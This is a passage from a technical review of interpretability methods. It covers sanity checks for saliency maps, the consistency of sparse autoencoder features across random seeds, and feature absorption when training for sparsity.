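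The proof also explains why the pictures look so good in convolutional networks. Each convolutional filter covers a small patch, and relatively few random filters are enough to recover a patch that size. Nie and colleagues got a recognisable cat from a random network with 256 filters, but only noise from 4,096 units that were each connected to the whole image.

In a trained network the recovery is partial. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The map then looks as if the network had picked out the object. The last few layers, which turn these patterns into a classification, make almost no difference to the map. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, which changed the classifier's answer to "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map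 changed a great deal and the guided map hardly at all. The guided map would therefore count as more stable under the usual test, which makes small changes to the input, even though the classifier's answer had changed.

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in a group of methods that pass only positive "relevance" back through the network. Among these is one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family of methods behind Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse maps. Each unit $j$ in a layer divides its relevance among the units $i$ below it according to how much each contributed positively to $j$:

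$$Z^+_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\; w_{ji}h_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; w_{jk}h_k)},$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. The map is the product of all these matrices, one per layer, applied to a vector that selects the class. No entry is negative. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. Such a matrix $c\gamma^\top$ turns any vector $v$ into a multiple of $c$, because $c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$. Researchers normalise saliency maps before showing them, so the multiple makes no difference.

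A small invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that an image has two pixels, the network has two classes, and every layer has the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The explanation of "cat" starts from the vector (1, 0) and the explanation of "dog" from (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
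| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.720, 0.280) | (0.560, 0.440) |
| 4 | (0.675, 0.325) | (0.650, 0.350) |
| 8 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.666, 0.334) |

The two explanations favour different pixels after one layer, but after eight layers both give two thirds of the relevance to the first pixel. Randomising the final layer would change only the starting vector, and starting from (0.3, 0.7) also leads to about (0.666, 0.334). Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For example, the matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) rotates every vector by the same angle, so the "cat" and "dog" vectors stay at right angles through any number of layers.

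Real networks have a different matrix in each layer, and convergence is slower where filters cover only small patches. To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues propagated pairs of random vectors back from late layers of two large classifiers and compared the results at early layers. For most of the methods that modify backpropagation, the two resulting vectors were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. In a picture of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, converged only after the researchers removed that interaction.

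Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Most pictures in the standard datasets contain one object, so a map that doesn't differ between classes still highlights the right thing, and people can easily blame the network when a map looks odd. They accept that such maps may sometimes be good enough. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for instance, simple local features predict the diagnosis, and the scan contains no competing object.

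### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail. An MNIST picture contains a digit on a blank background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network's map may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps then look alike even if the method depends on the model. Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, something that affects both the trained model and the images used to test it, and they average the comparison over several tasks $t$:

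$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for a model trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random model. A clear difference between the two maps on even one task that could include the image is enough to show that the method depends on the model.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks where the correct map should differ from the picture as a whole. In one, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed, and Yona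 and Greenfeld concluded that the test might be too weak to choose between methods.

Their result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It is consistent with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that trained convolutional layers determine which patches survive. In the espresso task, those layers had probably learned to discard the baboon. The map could still be nearly the same for every class. The random-logit test checks for this by keeping the model fixed and comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. When Sixt and colleagues ran it, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

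The choice of similarity measure also affects whether a method passes the tests. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that run from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the blank and real images. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended the method against the early version of the tests in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. The method's scores can be positive or negative, and it passes if researchers keep the signs when they compare maps but fails if they discard them.

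Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced much of the remaining similarity to multiplying the scores by the input. Multiplying random numbers by a picture gives a grainy copy of the picture. Without this step, the SSIM between maps before and after randomisation fell by almost half. Rank correlation dropped to near zero once the last layer was randomised, with or without the multiplication, so the same maps could pass on one measure and fail on another. On a language model that judged the sentiment of sentences, integrated gradients changed under randomisation whether or not the scores were multiplied by the input. Word vectors lack the visual structure of a photograph, and adding up the scores within each word cancelled much of the multiplication's effect.

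Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make the most thorough case against ranking methods by these tests. Some of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, which does badly on them. Their first objection concerns SSIM, which for two patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{k_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

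where $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ its variance, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ the covariance of the two patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole expression is close to zero. A "method" that returned random noise would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their success on the test may come from noise and not from any dependence on what the model learned.

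Their second objection is that cascading randomisation starts at the top layer and leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose that two equally large groups of units feed into a randomised unit, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

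Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map ought to stay similar then, so a method could score better on the randomisation test only by becoming less faithful.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation scores with an ablation test on 1,000 photographs. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order under randomisation. They acknowledge that blurred pictures are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Classifiers also probably need the edges and textures of the main object,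 so blurring whatever an edge-like map highlights could lower the prediction a lot even if the map depends little on the model. So neither test settles which of these methods is more faithful.

Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the model is fully random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied the complexity version to classifiers of satellite images, along with the random-logit test.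 It warns that the random-logit test can mislead when one class dominates the maps for both the target and the comparison class.

### What passing the test leaves open

Papers soon began to advertise that their methods passed, as the title *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows, and papers on new methods still report passing. *P-TAME* (2025) counts a sharp drop in SSIM as a pass. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses rank correlation and randomises the layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time, which partly answers the objection about order. The threshold for a pass also varies. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if the SSIM falls below 0.99, so a barely visible change is enough.

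A saliency map can pass the randomisation test and still misdescribe what the model computed. Even random noise passes, although it has no connection to the model. A failure is more informative, provided that the task allows the maps to differ and the randomisation changed the model's behaviour. Researchers have since applied the same test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Stability can also depend on the saliency method, as Elangovan and Ting (2026) show in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three image classifiers to sort chest X-rays into five categories, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and COVID-19. They first trained only the top of each network, then fine-tuned deeper layers as well. They compared each X-ray's maps before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 test images that all three classifiers got right both times. Their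 main measure was the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either, so 1 means complete agreement.

They drew the maps with two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each location in a layer separately, while Grad-CAM++ gives each of the layer's feature maps a single weight.

| Classifier | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
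| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 had the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last with both. The three classifiers were almost equally accurate. For X-rays of COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. A manufacturer could therefore make the same device look more or less stable by choosing the method. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to report at least two methods, and regulators to require that a medical device's approval specify its explanation method.

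They also recommend classifiers such as DenseNet201, whose explanations were about equally stable under both methods. That advice assumes that stable explanations are better. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the classifiers may have come to rely on different parts of the X-ray while giving the same correct answers. In that case a faithful map should have changed too, and the low overlap for ResNet50V2 could accurately reflect a large change in what it relied on. The study covers only two closely related methods and measures consistency alone, so it cannot show which maps, if any, marked what the classifiers used.

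## Whether features that reappear across random seeds are the model's own

When Elangovan and Ting fine-tuned their X-ray classifiers, a changed map could have reflected a changed classifier. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train several of them on one language model without changing it. Any difference between the SAEs must then come from how they were trained. Paulo and Belrose made such a comparison on Llama 3 8B and found a 30% overlap between SAEs of 131,000 latents. The other 70% seem unlikely to all be units that the model itself uses. Showing that the recurring 30% are such units would require separate evidence.

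### Matching latents

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in the next. Each latent has two vectors, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing between two runs with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle.

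Two SAEs trained on the much smaller model Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order, shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 latents. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found the same trend, with matches for 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the largest SAE also had twice as many latents active per input. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that the overlap is often below 50% and recommends reporting it alongside reconstruction error.

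Latents without a counterpart can still look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose report one labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with an autointerpretability score of 0.87 out of 1. Its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Shared latents had better labels on average, but a reader with only one SAE could not have known from this label that the latent would not recur.

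### When two SAEs have to agree

Song and colleagues think low overlap is largely avoidable, and they support this with a theorem about when a sparse description is unique. Write an activation as $x = Af$, where the columns of $A$ are the dictionary's $d$ directions and the code $f$ lists how active each latent is. A code is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are not zero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if, for any two $k$-sparse codes,

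$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' .$$

No activation can then be built in two different ways from $k$ or fewer directions. This holds exactly when every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. For example, suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a plane. If only one direction may be used, the point (1, 1) can be built in only one way. If two may be used, it is also the sum of the first two directions, so the condition fails.

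Now suppose that two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ both satisfy the condition, and both rebuild the same activations perfectly from $k$-sparse codes. If the activations are varied enough, the theorem guarantees that

$$A' = A P D ,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. The two runs have found the same directions. A suitably chosen set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ codes is varied enough.

Training a TopK SAE pushes towards these requirements, since it fixes $k$ and reduces the reconstruction error. Song and colleagues also prove that the spark condition holds whenever the encoder $E$ recovers every $k$-sparse code $f$ from its activation $Af$, so that $E(Af) = f$. Two different codes then can't produce the same activation, because the encoder returns only one code for each activation.

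Real SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. One TopK SAE that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had 16,384 latents, 20 of them active at a time. For an SAE of that size, the formula gives about $10^{133}$ codes, but they trained on only 500 million tokens. Fewer codes might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Real reconstructions are also imperfect. The theorem is therefore a reason to hope for agreement across seeds, but the amount of agreement has to be measured experimentally.

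In the first of these experiments, Song and colleagues made artificial activations from a known dictionary of 16 directions in eight dimensions, mixing three directions at a time. They scored each SAE's accuracy by comparing it with the true dictionary in the same way that PW-MCC, their consistency score, compares two runs. A TopK SAE with the right number of latents and the right $k$ scored 0.97, while a standard SAE, which uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty, scored 0.63. PW-MCC rose with the accuracy score during training and ended at a similar value. Under these conditions, agreement between runs was a good guide to whether the SAE had recovered the true dictionary.

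### Where agreement and accuracy part

In another experiment the SAE had 160 latents for 80 true directions. Its accuracy was 0.95, but its consistency (PW-MCC) was only 0.77. Some of this gap arises because accuracy averages over the 80 best matches, while PW-MCC averages over all 160 latents. But in a similar test with 40 true directions, well over 40 latents were highly similar to a true direction, so the surplus latents were not simply noise. The SAE had learned several approximations to the same direction, and which ones it learned varied between runs. A latent can therefore be close to a true feature and still have no good match in an SAE from another run.

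Both scores fell when the SAE had too few latents. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, accuracy was 0.75 and consistency was 0.60. Real SAEs may have too many latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones, because common concepts take up more than their share. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would rely on the less consistent group.

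SAEs trained from different seeds can also consistently learn the wrong set of features. In an appendix, Song and colleagues test the effect of choosing the wrong $k$, which is easy to do because nobody knows the right one for a real model. Their artificial data mixed eight of 40 true directions at a time, and they trained TopK SAEs with $k$ from 2 to 16. Accuracy was highest at $k = 8$, falling steeply below that and more gently above it. An SAE with too few active latents has to merge several true features into one latent or leave some out. If one way of merging them gives the best reconstruction, the SAEs from every seed may learn it. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may indicate "consistent but incomplete feature recovery".

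They advise trying several values of $k$ and looking for those with high PW-MCC. The appendix supports this only indirectly, because it reports accuracy at each $k$, not consistency. The theorem does not help here, because the spark condition at $k = 8$ requires every set of 16 directions to be linearly independent. The artificial activations had eight dimensions, so any nine directions were dependent.

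More generally, the theorem assumes a sparsity level $k$ and compares two dictionaries with each other under that assumption. Song and colleagues count it as a strength that the result holds "even in the absence of any ground truth information". But without ground truth, agreement between the dictionaries cannot show that the assumed $k$ was right, so a dictionary could be the only solution at its sparsity level and still have the wrong directions.

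### The disagreement over TopK

Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent across seeds than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse: their TopK SAEs reached a consistency score (PW-MCC) of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.47 and 0.57 for standard SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues later compared several designs on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar one reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable if one reappeared in at most 5%.

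| Type of SAE | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose and suggest some reasons for the conflict, one of which is inactive latents. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and many latents in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs were almost never active. Such latents receive little training, so they probably stay near their random starting directions and lower the average. Song and colleagues did not use the training loss term that Gerasimov and colleagues added to reactivate inactive latents.

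The choice of settings matters too. For each design, Song and colleagues kept the setting with the highest PW-MCC, which for TopK on Pythia-160M was $k = 20$, the smallest they tried. In the table, smaller values of $k$ also give more stable latents. None of these studies changed one of these factors at a time, so the explanation is still a guess. But the table does show that the most stable SAE, which a researcher choosing by stability alone would pick, was the worst at reconstructing the activations.

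### What recurring latents do

A stronger reason to trust recurring latents would be that the model's behaviour depends on them more. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 96 TopK SAEs, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 from different seeds. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated each latent's chance of reappearing as

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(a_i, a^{(s)}_j\right) \ge 0.7\right],$$

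where $a_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $a^{(s)}_j$ are the directions in SAE number $s$. The term in brackets counts 1 if that SAE contains a close enough direction and 0 otherwise. Most latents either recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, with fewer in between.

The researchers then switched off some latents in the SAE, fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. According to their labels, many unstable latents responded to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

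They also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatically written labels could still score well. Consistency therefore depends on what the model learned, so it passes a control that many saliency maps failed. This is evidence in its favour, but, as with saliency maps, passing the control does not show that an explanation is correct.

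Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across seeds, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this by finding the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents and checking how well those directions accounted for another SAE's unstable latents. The directions accounted for the second set nearly as well as the first. Similarly, two people can describe the same plane using pairs of axes that don't match.

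To check whether real features can fail to reappear across seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions. Eighty pointed in all directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The SAEs recovered the plane better than the directions in it, so low consistency may mean that a single latent is the wrong unit to look for. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability in real models arises this way. More training did not remove the instability, and about 8% of latents in their main setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

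All of these comparisons rely on the directions of vectors, and two latents with the same direction can be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents do the same thing. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li removed one latent's contribution and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, then separately removed the contribution of its match in another SAE and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error, added up over 500 images, was

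$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} .$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. The pass rate was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. When Li replaced the second SAE with one with random decoder directions, no pair passed.

In these three settings, a close match was necessary for a pair to pass but not sufficient. Every pair that passed had similarities above 0.7 for both its encoder and decoder vectors, but among all pairs above that threshold, the pass rates were 59%, 79% and 89%. In the middle layer of DINOv2, where the rate was 59%, about two in five latents with a close match affected the model differently from their match.

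The arithmetic shows why direction is not enough. At the layer where the SAE sits, the same kind of error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how far the latents are active on the same parts of the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose that the directions are identical and the strengths equal, so $c = r = 1$. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the error is 0.4 and the pair would fail. Li also made an extreme case by copying SAEs and shuffling their encoder vectors among the latents. Every decoder direction then had a perfect match, and none of the 640 pairs passed. PW-MCC, computed from decoder directions alone, would have given these copies a perfect score.

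### Agreement that the method builds in

Researchers can raise consistency without learning anything more about the model, most simply by starting every run from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from one seed, which probably helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers.

Archetypal SAEs, which restrict the dictionary's directions to combinations of typical data points to improve stability, appear to benefit from the same effect. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions, taken from the centres of data clusters, without the restriction. On the image model DINOv2, the mismatch between runs was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.243 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.068 for ordinary SAEs with the shared start. So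 the shared start explained the stability, and the restriction if anything reduced it. Comparing runs with different seeds is uninformative if they all start from the same directions.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use, the share found under all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty also disabled most of the dictionary. At one sparsity level, 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained in use. 35% of that is about 600 shared latents, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of shared latents may therefore have only roughly doubled, while the percentage rose more than tenfold.

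The surviving latents were somewhat more useful. Steering the model with one moved its text towards the labelled concept in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. The 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, because the labelling procedure produced no valid label for them. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that an unpenalised SAE of about 1,500 latents would learn similar features.

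*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that bears most directly on faithfulness. It introduces a successor to the method that splits a network's weights into components. The new method trains the components so that removing unneeded ones preserves the network's output, even when an adversary chooses which to remove. The researchers compared it with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to reproduce a layer's computation rather than its activations. A cross-layer transcoder can write to several later layers at once. For each vector found under one seed, the researchers took the most similar vector found under another seed, then averaged the similarities.

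| Method | Average similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Transcoders, usual loss | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual loss | 0.61 |
| Weight components, the two vectors of each | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| Weight components before training | 0.13 |

The usual loss trains a transcoder to reproduce a layer's full output. Transcoders trained this way agreed across seeds much better than the method designed for faithfulness. Agreement fell to 0.44 when transcoders were trained to preserve the model's final output instead, so the loss seems to matter more here than the kind of explanation. This may be because reproducing every detail of an activation constrains a transcoder more than preserving the final output does. But some of those details may not affect what the model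 does next, and an explanation could be consistent partly because it reproduces them.

By these figures, ranking methods by consistency would put the weight components, which were built for faithfulness, below an ordinary transcoder. Showing that the weight components are more faithful than the transcoders would take a different test. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these figures matter. They think many decompositions of a network might be equally faithful, in which case two runs could disagree without either being wrong. All else being equal, they would prefer a consistent method, but they consider faithfulness closer to what researchers want.

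### When the model changes too

In all these SAE experiments, the model stayed fixed. If researchers retrain the model, a faithful explanation may have to change. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, trained 1,000 logistic regression models to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements, and explained each model with SHAP. Logistic regression is a useful case because the explanation has little room to be wrong. The model multiplies each measurement by a coefficient and adds up the results, and SHAP measures how much each product differs from its average.

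For one split of the data into training and test sets, the models fell into two groups of 663 and 337 based on their explanations. One group gave more weight to the size of the tumour's cells, and the other to their shape and variability. Both groups were about 96% accurate. In another split, a model from one group gave a tumour a 72% chance of being malignant, while a model from the other gave it 4%. The estimates differed by more than 30 percentage points for 15 of the roughly 170 tumours in that test set. An explanation that stayed the same across these models would have hidden the difference.

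The seed did not cause this variation. Bensmail's training procedure always gives the same model for the same data and settings. The explanations formed one group when the regularisation strength (a setting that limits the size of the coefficients) was fixed, and split into two only when it varied. The two groups may also be less distinct than they seem, because the explanations lie along a smooth curve as the strength changes, and a clustering algorithm can divide such a curve into two groups. Bensmail argues against this reading because both groups contain models from the whole range of strengths, but that is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which the strength and the data determine the model.

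People often respond to unstable explanations by averaging them. In Bensmail's data, the average fell between the two groups, where there were few models. Averaging over another 1,000 such models would probably give almost the same result, so the average would be very stable, but it would describe most of the individual models poorly.

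## Whether a sparser explanation is a truer one

Comparing SAEs across seeds cannot reveal an error that training for sparsity produces every time. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such an error, which they called feature absorption. It can occur even when an SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly.

### A dictionary that is sparser than the model

Suppose a model represents "this word starts with S" with a direction $a$ and "this word is 'short'" with a direction $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. In half the inputs, the word starts with S but is not "short", so the activation is $a$. In the other half, the word is "short", which also starts with S, so the activation is $a+b$. The true dictionary is $\{a, b\}$, but an SAE could learn $\{a, (a+b)/\sqrt{2}\}$.

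| | True dictionary $\{a, b\}$ | Absorbed dictionary $\{a, (a+b)/\sqrt{2}\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Latent activity on $a$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent activity on $a+b$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average number of active latents (L0) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average total activity (L1) | 1.5 | 1.21 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly. The absorbed one has fewer active latents and a lower L1 penalty, which is the sparsity term in the standard SAE loss. No dictionary of length-1 directions has a lower L1 penalty here, because the latent activities needed to build a vector from such directions add up to at least the vector's length.

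If the SAE can use only one latent per input, the absorbed dictionary is also the unique solution. A single direction can reconstruct only multiples of itself, so one latent must lie along $a$ and the other along $a+b$. Every successful run finds these two directions, so the runs score perfectly on cross-seed consistency. Song and colleagues' uniqueness theorem applies here, but it guarantees only that the runs agree, and the dictionary they agree on is wrong.

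Both latents would also get readable labels, since one is active only on words that start with S and the other only on "short". But the "starts with S" latent is inactive on half the inputs that contain $a$, so a reader who trusted its label would conclude that the model had not represented the first letter of "short". The gap is easy to miss because people usually label a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly, and "short" would not be among them.

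Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $p_{10}$ be the share of inputs with only the broad feature (here "starts with S"), and $p_{11}$ the share with both features. Let $\delta$ measure absorption, from 0 for the true dictionary to 1 for full absorption. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the average total activity is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta),$$

which falls as $\delta$ grows. Their penalty ignores the length of the decoder directions, so in the example above it would fall to 1 and not 1.21. Taking length into account makes the fall smaller but does not reverse it.

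They also trained SAEs on artificial activations with four known features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the latent for the narrower one.

The "short" example comes from a real SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Its latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short", where latent 1085 is active instead. Latent 1085 points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S-words, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

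Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed the latents one at a time. Removing latent 1085 damaged the answer far more than removing any other. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. This suggests that the model uses "starts with S" as a unit even on "short", which the label on latent 6510 hides. Paulo and Belrose might still not call the absorbed dictionary a mistake, because they see an SAE as one of many useful ways to divide up activations.

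Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs and hundreds of public ones. It was more common in sparser SAEs and in those with larger dictionaries. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent produces most of the effect the main one would normally have.

Allowing more latents to be active at once reduces absorption but makes them less precise. In SAEs with a low L0, first-letter latents were seldom active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with a high L0, they were active on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones. None did as well as a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. A latent used to monitor a behaviour such as deception could therefore have a convincing label and still fail to activate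 on some instances of that behaviour.

### Too few active latents

Absorption requires one feature to depend on another, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, describe a more general problem that arises when an SAE has fewer latents active than the model has features active. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, on average 11 active at a time, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. At 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. At 18, it mixed some features together but still learned many correctly. At 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for the most common features were especially bad.

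A small invented example shows why. Suppose that features $a$ and $b$ each occur alone in 10% of inputs, occur together in 20%, and are both absent from the rest. Again they have length 1 and are at right angles, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. With the true directions, it must leave out one feature whenever both occur, which gives an average squared error of 0.20. If each direction tilts 10 degrees towards the other, the SAE makes small errors when a feature occurs alone but recovers part of the missing feature when both occur, and the average error falls to 0.14. For small angles, the added error grows with the square of the angle and the reduction grows in proportion to the angle, so some tilt always lowers the average error here, even though it makes both latents slightly wrong.

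Most features in a real model probably occur with some features more often than chance and with others less often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents take on a positive component of the features they occur with more often and a negative component of those they occur with less often. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom occur together. In one experiment with five features, they started an SAE from the true directions but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of the correct 2, and training moved it away from those directions. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

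This undermines a common way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest error at each level of sparsity. In the 50-feature experiment, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73. The true dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so a researcher using this method would have rejected it.

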